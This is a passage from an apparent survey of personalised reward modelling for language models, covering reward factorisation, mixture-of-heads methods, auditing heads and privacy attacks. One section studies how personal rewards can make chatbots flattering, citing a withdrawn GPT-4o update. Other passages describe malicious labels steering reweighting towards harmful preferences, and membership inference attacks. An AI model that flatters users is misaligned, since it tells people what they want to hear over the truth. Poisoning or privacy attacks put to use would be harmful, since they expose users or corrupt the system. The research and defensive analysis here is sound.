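Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of this design in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They start with a pretrained model that describes each response by $d$ features, then learn a function that reduces these to $K$ numbers while fitting each training user's weights on those numbers. For a new user, they freeze the function and fit only the weights. Their guarantee requires the training users' weights to vary in every direction. If no training user cared about humour, the data might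 not be enough to learn how to score it for a new user who does.

Park and colleagues also consider people who misreport their preferences. Misreporting to a purely personal model mostly harms the person who does it, but it can benefit them when developers combine everyone's preferences into one policy. Suppose three people state how often a chatbot should give the longer answer, and the developers take the average. Two say 40%. The third wants 70%, but reporting that honestly gives an average of only 50%. Reporting 100% instead raises the average to 60%, which is closer to what that person wants.

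Their mechanism asks people for probabilities instead of single choices and charges them for each report, so that honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do. The idea comes from auction theory, where a standard rule charges each person for the loss their report causes the others. If losses are squared distances, an honest report leaves the third person with a loss of 0.04 and a charge of 0.02, or 0.06 in total. Exaggerating cuts the loss to 0.01 but raises the charge to 0.08, for a total of 0.09. Developers could perhaps adjust hired annotators' pay this way, but it is hard to see how they would charge ordinary chatbot users.

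### About ten answers from each user

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) turned weighted base rewards into a practical system. They arrange the training labels in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by a few underlying patterns, gives a first estimate of the base rewards and weights. Training then refines both using the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty on large weights. Without the decomposition or the penalty, results varied much more between runs.

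The system chooses each question for a new user based on what it hasn't yet learned about them. If the user has already shown a clear preference for short answers, comparing another short answer with a long one would reveal little new. Comparing a formal answer with a casual one of the same length would be more useful. The system finds the direction in which the user's weights are most uncertain and generates two responses that differ in that direction. It did as well with 15 of these questions as with more than 40 random ones.

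Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise answers. After 5, 10 and 20 answers, it scored 77%, 83% and 85%, compared with 78%, 80% and 80% for variational preference learning. The researchers describe these scores as a measure of prediction (AUC) in the text but as win rates in the table. Either way, the weighted sum improved more with additional answers.

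They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned from the first 15 choices, then personalised GPT-4o's answers for the rest. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is some of the best evidence for personal rewards, because real people judged complete answers. But the comparison was with GPT-4o's default answers, not with answers that the same procedure had adjusted to an average user's taste, so some of the gain may not come from personalisation.

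The training data are harder to obtain than a new user's answers because many people must judge the same pairs. PRISM has little such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues added about 50 simulated judgments for each prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also criticises reward factorisation for treating a user's estimated weights as exact. Shenfeld and colleagues use uncertainty to choose questions, but their final reward relies on a single estimate of the weights.

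*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) personalises the network itself. Each user gets a low-rank adapter $B W_u$, where all users share the matrix $B$ and each has their own $W_u$. This can represent differences that a weighted sum of common scores would miss, but it takes more data. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an adapter of rank 8, $W_u$ has 32,768 entries, whereas a weighted sum of eight base rewards needs only eight weights per user. In the paper's theory, the number of labels each user must supply grows with the size of $W_u$ plus that user's share of $B$. With many users, sharing $B$ therefore only roughly halves the number of labels each user must supply, compared with separate adapters.

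With Llama-3 8B, the method correctly predicted 74.7% of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method. The test used the five people who had supplied the most labels, so it is poor evidence of how well the method would work for a new user with ten labels.

### Learning where to start

Fitting weights from scratch works badly when a user has given only a few labels. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, therefore learn a starting point from which a small adjustment suits most people. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, splits each training user's labels into two sets. It takes one step from the shared starting weights $w_0$ to reduce the loss on the first set:

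$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_u(w_0)$$

It then measures the loss on the second set and adjusts both $w_0$ and the base rewards to reduce that loss. Training therefore optimises performance after adaptation rather than before it. A new user's weights start at $w_0$ and need only one or a few steps to adapt.

The method also gives more weight to users whose loss stays high after adaptation. It multiplies each user's loss by $\sigma\big((\mathcal{L}_u-\tau)/\gamma\big)$, where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. With $\tau = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a user with a loss of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.65 and one with a loss of 0.3 gets 0.35. This resembles worst-group training applied to individuals, and it has a similar weakness in that it also gives more weight to users whose loss is high only because their choices are inconsistent.

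Cai and colleagues compared methods on real choices from PRISM and Reddit summaries. New PRISM users gave about three conversations each, and new Reddit users gave 50 labels each. The two Reddit columns differ in how many labels each training user gave.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 labels | Reddit, 150 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
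| LoRe (weighted base rewards) | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe (written persona) | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

These figures are for new users. The last row uses the older of two underlying reward models, which makes the comparison fairer. The gain over one shared reward is only 0.7 to 1.3 points. Variational preference learning gains nothing here, although it gained between 8 and 29 points on the simulated users of UltraFeedback-P.

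Most of the benefit comes from the starting point. Accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1% without it, and to 64.5% without the extra weight for hard-to-serve users. The extra weight raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users from 37.2% to 37.9%, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Results below 50% are partly due to bad luck, since each person had only a few test conversations.

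Cai and colleagues found that using more than two base rewards made little difference. With two, a user's ranking of responses depends only on the direction of their weight vector, which a single angle describes. Either these users differed in fairly simple ways, or they gave too few labels to reveal more complicated differences. The simulated users in other studies were easier to tell apart because the researchers had given them distinct tastes.

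### A written profile instead

A capable language model can judge responses using a plain-language description of the user, such as "prefers short answers and dislikes jargon". SynthesizeMe (in the table above) writes such a description from a user's past choices and gives it to a language model judge. Its results on PRISM and Reddit are close to those of variational preference learning, so neither form of description has a clear advantage on real choices.

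Shenfeld and colleagues tested instructions that PRISM's participants had written for a chatbot, and got a more one-sided result. Answers that followed these instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time, while their method won 76.7% of comparisons after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But language models supplied many of the training labels and judged the answers, which probably favoured the method trained on those labels. People may also describe their tastes badly, in which case their choices would be better evidence.

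*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Every user has a list of points that a good answer should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to each question that covered these points and one that avoided them, and a reward model had to pick the answer that covered them. The table shows some of the scores from April 2026.

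| Judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B (ordinary reward model) | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |

These scores are easy to misread because the judges did not receive the user's profile. They scored above chance partly because the answers that met a user's needs were also somewhat better in general. On questions about society, for example, human raters gave those answers 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.30 for the others. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage in judging answers it had written. Each user had only one question, so the personalised methods lacked the repeated choices they rely on.

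In a separate test of profiles, Ma and colleagues found that adding a user's raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy. They then trained a planner, a model that reads the history and lists what the user probably wants from this answer. With the planner's list, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the score without a profile. Judges given the true list of what the user wanted were almost always right. Capable models can therefore apply a good description, and the hard part is working out from someone's history what they want now.

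A higher score on the benchmark may not mean better answers. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their benchmark scores and by the quality of the answers they produced. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train the policy. The correlations for two earlier test sets were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six models, even 0.37 is weak evidence that the benchmark predicts answer quality.

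Whatever their accuracy, written profiles have a practical advantage over vectors and weights: users can read them and correct mistakes.

### Does a personal reward learn to flatter?

A chatbot is sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear. A personal reward model could encourage this, because a preference label doesn't record whether someone liked an answer's style or liked being agreed with.

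Suppose users are evenly split on a disputed question, and each picks the answer that agrees with them 80% of the time. The labels for a shared reward are then evenly split too, so it gives both answers the same score. A personal reward favours the agreeable answer by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, and policy training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of that answer by about a million. Averaging preferences happens to prevent flattery here, but it would not prevent flattery that nearly everyone enjoys, such as praise.

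Poddar and colleagues warn that personalised models could become sycophantic, and Cai and colleagues warn that they could reinforce users' biases, but neither team measured these effects. The UF-P-2 dataset shows how personalisation can work against honesty. Half of its simulated users cared only about helpfulness and the other half about honesty, and it contains only pairs of responses on which the two groups disagreed. For the users who cared about helpfulness, the prediction scored as correct was therefore always the response that GPT-4 had rated less honest. The high accuracy of variational preference learning on this dataset depends partly on predicting those choices.

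Poddar and colleagues suggest that developers could list topics on which the chatbot should not personalise. The chatbot could also return to more widely shared values when a user's preferences are very unusual or when users disagree strongly about a response. But detecting unusual users requires a meaningful prior, and setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the term that ties $z$ to the prior. Cai and colleagues propose keeping each user's rewards close to those of other users, or adding a shared safety model that can block harmful answers whatever their personal score.

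Developers might also give accuracy a fixed weight that users can't change. This is difficult with learned base rewards because they have no fixed meaning. They can be mixed together without changing any prediction, as long as each user's weights are adjusted to match, so accuracy may be spread across several of them. A separate accuracy score would avoid this problem, but developers would still have to decide which disagreements are about taste and which are about fact.

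## Hidden groups and a router that weighs them (2025)

Inferring a vector or a set of weights for a user takes several labels from that user, but most public preference data don't show which labels came from the same person. Shen and colleagues, who proved the lower limit on a single reward's loss, designed MiCRo for such anonymous data. It learns several rewards from plain preference pairs, then trains a router to weigh them according to the request and what the user says they want.

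### Learning the heads

MiCRo puts $K$ reward heads on one shared language model. A small router reads the prompt $x$ and gives each head a weight $f_k(x)$, and the weights sum to 1. If $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ gives to the recorded choice under the Bradley-Terry model, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,p_k \;+\; \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\log f_k(x)\Big], \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

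The first term trains the mixture to predict the choice. Suppose two heads have equal weights and give the observed choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The mixture's probability is 0.55, so the loss is 0.60. If the heads were separate models, this label would change the second head's margin 3.5 times as strongly as the first's, because the second head's prediction was worse. In the mixture the ratio is only 1.3, since a head is corrected less when another head already gives the choice a high probability. Heads can therefore keep preferences that contradict some of the labels.

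The second term is lowest when all heads have equal weight, which keeps any one head from dominating. With two heads, moving the weights from 50/50 to 90/10 adds 0.18 to the loss. With ten heads, relying on one alone adds 1.15. A predictor that starts at even odds can reduce its loss by only 0.69, even if it becomes perfect, so picking a single head will hardly ever lower the total loss at this stage. The penalty applies to each prompt separately, so it also discourages heads from specialising in particular prompts.

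Shen and colleagues used GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an open reward model with 3 billion parameters, and kept its main network frozen. Training only the heads and the router took up to four hours on four GPUs. They used five or ten heads, depending on the dataset. Using too few heads lowered accuracy. Extra heads did little harm in the first stage but needed more examples in the second.

### Tuning the router with Hedge

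In the second stage, the heads stay fixed and the router learns which of them suit which wishes. Each example is a preference pair with a stated context, such as a request for clear and easy instructions, added to the prompt. The update comes from Hedge, an online-learning algorithm that keeps a weight for each of several predictors and shrinks the weights of those that predict badly:

$$\omega_k = \frac{f_k\,e^{-\mathcal{L}_k/\tau}}{\sum_j f_j\,e^{-\mathcal{L}_j/\tau}} = \frac{f_k\,p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j f_j\,p_j^{1/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_k = -\log p_k$$

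The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly one example counts. With the same two heads, equal starting weights and $\tau = 1$, the new weights are

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73, \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.27$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the old weights as the prior and the heads' probabilities as the likelihoods. A second example like the first would raise the first head's weight to 0.88. Group robust preference optimisation uses almost the same formula with the opposite sign, because it raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

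Hedge requires the user's choice, which isn't available for a new request. The router therefore learns to predict the updated weights from the prompt and context alone. After training, it can weigh the heads without any labels from that user.

In the experiments, Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which is very far from Bayes' rule. At 0.001, if two heads start with equal weight, one that gives the choice a probability of 0.51 gets about 400 million times the weight of one that gives it 0.50. Each target therefore puts nearly all its weight on one head, and the router learns how often each head wins in a given context. A head that narrowly wins six examples out of ten and fails badly on the other four would get more weight than a head that comes a close second every time.

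### Small gains over a good single reward

The main tests used two datasets, neither of which records who made a choice. Shen and colleagues used HelpSteer2's ratings to make a set of pairs for each of the five attributes, with the higher-rated response marked as chosen. The same two responses can then appear with opposite labels, for example when the more helpful one is less verbose. They removed training pairs on which all the attributes agreed.

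The second dataset, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), comes from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo generated pairs of responses and two criteria for each pair, so that the better response depends on the criterion. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion favours nutritional and historical facts, and the second the economic impact on the food industry. People only checked samples of 100, where they agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time, although Shen and colleagues call the dataset human-labelled.

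The router trained on 50 examples with context per attribute, which makes 250 for HelpSteer2 and 450 for the nine RPR attributes used. The table shows accuracy averaged over the attributes.

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Static mixture (same weights for every prompt) | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| HyRe | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| MiCRo's heads, weighted by HyRe | 78.8% | 89.7% |
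| ArmoRM | 71.1% | 84.0% |

MiCRo comes close to ArmoRM, the 19-attribute model, on RPR and beats it on HelpSteer2, even though ArmoRM is larger and learned from detailed ratings. The static mixture's RPR figure is doubtful because its scores on all nine attributes are identical to those reported for a static mixture trained on HelpSteer2. One of the two rows is probably a copying error. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the static mixture scored 60.6% on RPR, slightly below a single reward.

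The 16-point gain on RPR also overstates MiCRo's advantage over a single reward. Training on RPR's contradictory labels had left the single reward with 88% accuracy for humour and 33% for scientific rigour. A single reward trained on preference-700K, a large collection of public preference data, scored 80.0% on the same RPR test. MiCRo trained on preference-700K scored 81.1%, a difference of about seven of the 699 test pairs. The gain on RPR was larger when both methods trained on HelpSteer2, with MiCRo scoring 81.3% and the single reward 77.5%.

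A reward model can also use a stated wish without a mixture. Pitis and colleagues put RPR's criteria directly into the prompt of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy rose from 51.0% without the criterion to 86.7% with it, and to 98.5% after fine-tuning on data that included RPR. Their test covered all of RPR's attributes and their fine-tuning used far more examples with context than MiCRo did, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if users can say what they want, including it in the reward model's prompt is a strong alternative to a mixture.

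The router does not make full use of the heads. Choosing the best head for each attribute would give 81.1% on HelpSteer2 and 92.1% on RPR, although this choice relies on the test results. For creativity, the best head scored 90%, while the tuned router scored 63%, below the single reward's 68%. Tripling the number of router examples raised the router's score only to 67%.

### Weights from a user's own labels

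HyRe, short for hypothesis reweighting, replaces the router with a few labels from the target user. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train many heads on the same preference pairs. Each head's output includes a fixed random component, which helps to keep the heads from all learning the same function. For a new user, the method then takes three steps:

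1. The user labels a few preference pairs.
2. The system counts each head's errors on those pairs.
3. It weights each head in proportion to $e^{-\text{errors}}$ and uses the weighted average from then on.

If one head makes one error and another makes three, the first gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the second. Counting errors limits the damage from a mistaken label. Under the log loss that Hedge uses in MiCRo, a head that gave the recorded choice a probability of 0.001 would have its weight multiplied by 0.001, whereas counting one error would multiply it by 0.37. On one set of prompts that a chatbot should refuse, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with error counts, but only to 62.3% with log loss. This problem affects MiCRo less because it normalises the weights for each example, so a mistaken label affects only the target for that example.

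Lee and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 worked best with at least five labels. At 0.1 or below, the weights collapsed onto one head and further labels hardly helped. Using 100 heads adds only 0.03% to the parameters of a 2-billion-parameter model, and nothing needs retraining.

Reweighting can't supply a preference that the heads lack. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, equal weights gave 50.9% accuracy and HyRe raised this to 57.7%, while fine-tuning on the same kind of data reached 73.3%. But fine-tuning cut accuracy on the helpfulness data to 32.1%, while HyRe kept it at 64.2%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, ten labels for each RewardBench test set raised overall accuracy from 94.0% to 95.0%. In most of these tests, HyRe adapts to a dataset or task rather than to one person.

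In the comparison with MiCRo, HyRe had 16 labelled test examples for each attribute. Combined with MiCRo's heads, it beat MiCRo's own router, by 7.5 points on RPR. Good heads and a few labels from the user seem to work better than a router that relies on a stated context, but the router doesn't require a new user to label anything.

The heads may not need training. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) represents each preference pair as the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction serves as a reward head, with HyRe-style weights for each user. With a 2-billion-parameter model, one such head reached 96% accuracy on humour in RPR, against 69% for a trained single head. The PCA head was the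 best of 100 on a small test set, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

### Attributes and topics instead of people

MiCRo's theory describes hidden groups of people, but its training data mix attributes of responses. The labels for helpfulness and verbosity come from the same HelpSteer2 ratings, so a head that recovers one of them has learned an attribute that someone had already named. This is a useful check that the method can separate conflicting labels, but it isn't evidence that the method can find groups of users.

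The ten heads trained on RPR also look less varied than their number suggests. These three are typical:

| Head | Clarity | Scientific rigour | Creativity | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 13% | 86% | 89% |
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 33% | 35% |
| 9 | 92% | 89% | 46% | 94% |

Six heads broadly resemble head 1 and favour creative answers, three resemble head 4 and favour precise ones, and head 9 falls in between. Cai and colleagues similarly found little benefit from more than two base rewards.

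Preference pairs may also contain too little information to identify the groups. Saravanan and colleagues proved that different populations can produce the same anonymous labels. Comparisons across many pairs narrow the possibilities but may not leave only one. *MoPLEx* (2026) makes the general point that different mixtures can produce the same ranking probabilities when the rankings are short. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

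Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined what the heads learn when the preference pairs were not built from attributes. They retrained MiCRo on people's choices between Reddit answers, using the same 3-billion-parameter base model. They compared it with an ordinary mixture, which lacks MiCRo's penalty, and with a sparse mixture, which has three other penalties. The first of these penalties makes the router favour a few heads for each prompt, the second keeps all heads in use across prompts, and the third discourages heads from making the same judgments.

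| Mixture | Evenness of weights (1 = equal) | Topic purity | Accuracy on Reddit | Accuracy on RPR after 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.996 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 53.5% |
| MiCRo | 1.000 | 50.3% | 72.6% | 53.3% |
| Sparse | 0.157 | 84.8% | 70.2% | 72.1% |

Topic purity is the share of a head's most strongly routed prompts that belong to its main topic, such as cooking or fiction. MiCRo's router gave all heads practically equal weight. MiCRo's penalty can't be the only reason, because the ordinary mixture weighted its heads almost as evenly.

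The last column shows results for models trained on preference-700K, with their routers then adapted to each RPR attribute. Adaptation raised the sparse mixture's score by 25.8 points and MiCRo's by 9.4. A single reward scored 45%, compared with 80% in Shen and colleagues' version of the test, probably because the prompts in this test did not state the criterion. The advantage of sparse routing also depends on the training data. When the models were trained on LMArena, another preference dataset, the sparse mixture reached 79.2%, MiCRo 76.4% and HyRe 80.0%.

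Another test simulated five users, each with a different weighting of ten existing reward models. Adapting MiCRo's router to 50 of a user's choices lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points, to 92.6%. Adapting the sparse mixture raised its accuracy by 2.5 points, to 94.1%, although part of that gain only made up for a lower starting point. These are the closest tests of MiCRo on individual users, and they give little reason to think that its standard training finds groups of people.

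When the sparse mixture was trained on preference-700K, its heads specialised in types of request, such as competition maths, computer code or legal advice. This is as expected, because its router, like ArmoRM's gate, takes only the prompt as input. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) uses routing explicitly for this purpose, sending each pair of responses to whichever complete reward model is likely to judge it most accurately. This avoids running every model, but it treats disagreement between reward models as error rather than as a difference in taste.

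Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their contexts are explicit and partly synthetic, whereas real users often reveal what they want only through conversation or behaviour. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) mixes whole policies instead of reward heads. It suggests giving the router data about the user, so that developers can personalise the system by tuning the router alone, but the router in its supporting experiment took the prompt as input. Some later federated designs train routers across clients.

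### Auditing and masking heads

A mixture can preserve harmful preferences that a single reward would average away. If 5% of labels favour abusive answers, a single reward mostly follows the other 95%, but training a mixture can lower the loss by fitting one head to the 5%. A router tuned to a user who likes such answers could then give that head more weight.

Shen and colleagues propose auditing the heads before use. Developers would run each head on safety datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the better response is known, and mask any head that gives unusually high scores to the rejected responses. People would also inspect the answers each head scores highly. Masking sets a head's weight to zero and rescales the others, so if three heads have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the third changes the first two to 0.625 and 0.375. The heads are fixed before the router is tuned, so developers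 can remove one without retraining the rest. Shen and colleagues did not test the procedure.

Masking would offer a limited guarantee. MiCRo takes a weighted average of the heads' probabilities, so if every remaining head gives the safe response in a pair the higher probability, the mixture does too, whatever the weights. But a head that passes an audit with 95% accuracy can still rank the harmful response higher in the other 5% of pairs, and the router might give that head most of the weight on those pairs.

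Developers could also mask the wrong head if they judge it by the prompts it receives. One head in the sparse mixture specialised in requests for illegal, harmful or sexually explicit help. Developers can't tell from those prompts alone whether the head favours refusals or compliance, so removing it might make the system less safe.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), therefore examines the pairs on which a head contributes most to the decision. A head's contribution is its routing weight multiplied by the difference between its scores for the two responses. A head with a weight of 0.6 and a score difference of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a difference of 2 contributes 0.4.

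On Reddit data, the head and the full model preferred the same response in 93% of the pairs selected this way, compared with 78% of those selected by routing weight. Removing the head changed about 8% of decisions under either method, so the new method wasn't better at finding pairs where a head was decisive. It also can't ensure that a head has one clear preference to describe.

Auditing the heads doesn't check the examples that set their weights. Lee and colleagues warn that someone could steer HyRe towards harmful preferences by supplying malicious labels for these examples. They suggest filtering the labels and logging them with the resulting weights. The logs would let developers trace a harmful change, but would also record each user's choices.

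## What these methods collect from users, and the case against pooling it

Papers on federated preference learning usually give privacy as the reason for leaving data with users. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that most people won't share their prompts and preferences, and that European and Californian law "prohibit the use of users' private data for model training without explicit consent". In *FedPDPO*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) say that preference data in fields such as medicine and finance typically can't be shared. This argument rules out centralised personalisation only if centralised methods need data from their own users and developers can't pool that data safely or lawfully.

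### Data for training and data for use

| Method | Recorded for training | Needed from each user |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute scores (DPA, SteerLM) | Ratings of responses | Weights or target scores |
| Merged policies | Preference pairs or a reward for each style | Merging weights or choices from a list |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Choices linked by annotator | Nothing |
| Group robust preference optimisation | Preference pairs with a group label, such as nationality | The group label |
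| User vectors and personal weights | Several linked choices from each of many people | Roughly 2 to 50 choices |
| Written profiles | Nothing, if a general language model is the judge | Past choices or a description |
| MiCRo | Unlinked preference pairs, some with a stated context | A stated wish |
| HyRe | Unlinked preference pairs | Roughly 5 to 16 choices |

None of these methods needs training data from the people who will use the system. Paid annotators can rate responses, state their nationality or judge many pairs under one random identifier. Language models can supply labels too, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback and for the simulated users in several experiments. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) uses a language model to turn an ordinary preference pair into a description of a user who would prefer one of the responses. Developers can then train on these descriptions without collecting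 any user's history.

The substitutes may be worse than real users' data. Wu and colleagues point out that the preferences of paid labellers and ChatGPT may differ from those of real users. Simulated users can also make personalisation look easier than it is, as they did for variational preference learning. Developers therefore have a good reason to want real users' data, even though the methods can run without it.

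Several methods need the user's own choices once the system is in use, but they need them only one user at a time. A server could train the base rewards on annotators' data and send those rewards to a user's phone, which would then fit that user's personal weights. This works only if the phone can run the reward model, but it would allow centralised training without pooling users' choices.

### Feedback in commercial assistants

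Large assistants use feedback from real users. In May 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an update to GPT-4o had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. It had withdrawn the update because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users of Claude whether it could train on their chats, and set a five-year retention period for those who agreed.

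ChatGPT's documented personalisation works mostly through text, which makes it closer to a written profile than to a personal reward model. Users can write standing instructions, and since April 2025 the assistant has been able to draw on past chats as well as saved memories.

When an assistant runs on a company's servers, the company receives the user's prompts, even though federated training could keep the ratings on the user's device. Wu and colleagues instead consider a small language model that runs on the phone, where the server never sees the conversation. Zhu and colleagues consider separate institutions, such as hospitals, that each hold their own records. Pooling data would expose much more in these two settings than in a cloud chatbot.

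### What choices reveal

The prompt is often the most sensitive part of a preference record. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Few people fit that description, so the message could identify the user even without a name.

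For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves, then asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, to infer each person's characteristics from the rest. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information about country and gender.

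These were chats rather than preference labels, and language alone probably identified many of the Brazilians. The model also made systematic mistakes. It classified half of the women as men and placed half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain. It put no user aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. So even after names and explicit self-descriptions are deleted, a model can still infer some users' traits correctly and make false assumptions about others.

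A user's choices can reveal sensitive information even without the prompts. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014) uses a survey in which 1,218 Americans gave their politics and rated 50 television shows, on the premise that the ratings could reveal their politics. In the 70/30 example, a user who votes for B on two similar pairs has a 96% chance of belonging to the minority. If nearly everyone in the minority shares a religion, those two votes also reveal the user's probable religion. Personalisation relies on this kind of inference, so data that are more useful for it also tend to be more sensitive.

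### What trained models reveal

An outsider may be able to work out from the finished model whether a particular record was in its training set, which is called a membership inference attack. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, compared the probabilities that a trained policy and its starting model gave to the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. A large shift towards the chosen response suggests that the policy was trained on that pair.

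The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random training pair above a random unused one, so 0.5 is guessing. For Mistral-7B trained on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the score was 0.93 with DPO but only 0.52 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The model trained with reinforcement learning also had a higher average reward, so the extra privacy did not obviously make the model worse. On film reviews, an easier task, the attack was close to guessing for both methods (0.56 for DPO and 0.51 for reinforcement learning).

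The attacker in these tests had access to the model's probabilities and to the starting model it was trained from, which is realistic for open models but not for most commercial ones. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) also found that the effectiveness of such attacks varies greatly with the model, the data and the set-up.

Models can also reproduce training text. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginning of a training example and checked whether they completed it almost word for word. A model fine-tuned directly on the examples memorised 17.6% of them. When the same examples were used only to train the reward model, the final policy memorised 0.9%. Two other models memorised 18% and 20% when trained with identity preference optimisation, which, like DPO, trains the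 policy directly on preferences.

A reward model passes on little of its training text because the policy receives only scores from it. But searching for near-exact matches may miss much of the training text that a model does reveal. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) estimates that this method would undercount the training data recoverable from open models at least tenfold.

None of these experiments attacked a personalised reward model. Feng and colleagues' theory implies that smaller training sets carry more risk, so models fitted to one person or a small group may be more vulnerable. A stored user vector is sensitive even without such an attack, because anyone who obtains it along with the reward network can predict the user's choices.

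### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what a training procedure releases. Cho and Sun use the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $E$,

$$P\big(M(D) \in E\big) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D') \in E\big) + \delta$$

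Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose $\delta = 0$ and an observer starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data. After seeing the model, the observer can be at most 73% sure at $\varepsilon = 1$, but up to 98% sure at $\varepsilon = 4$.

Some methods protect the label but not the prompt. In randomised response, users report their true choice with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite choice otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, 73% of the reports are true, and the share of labels favouring A in the 70/30 example falls from 69% to 59%. Developers know how often labels flip, so they can correct for it, but they need about five times as many labels to estimate the share as accurately as they could without the flips.

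In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), a method with private labels had a win rate of 55.4% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 60.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$, against 70.4% for ordinary DPO. Part of the gap may come from other differences between the methods. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results close to those of ordinary DPO at $\varepsilon = 1$ and slightly worse ones at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

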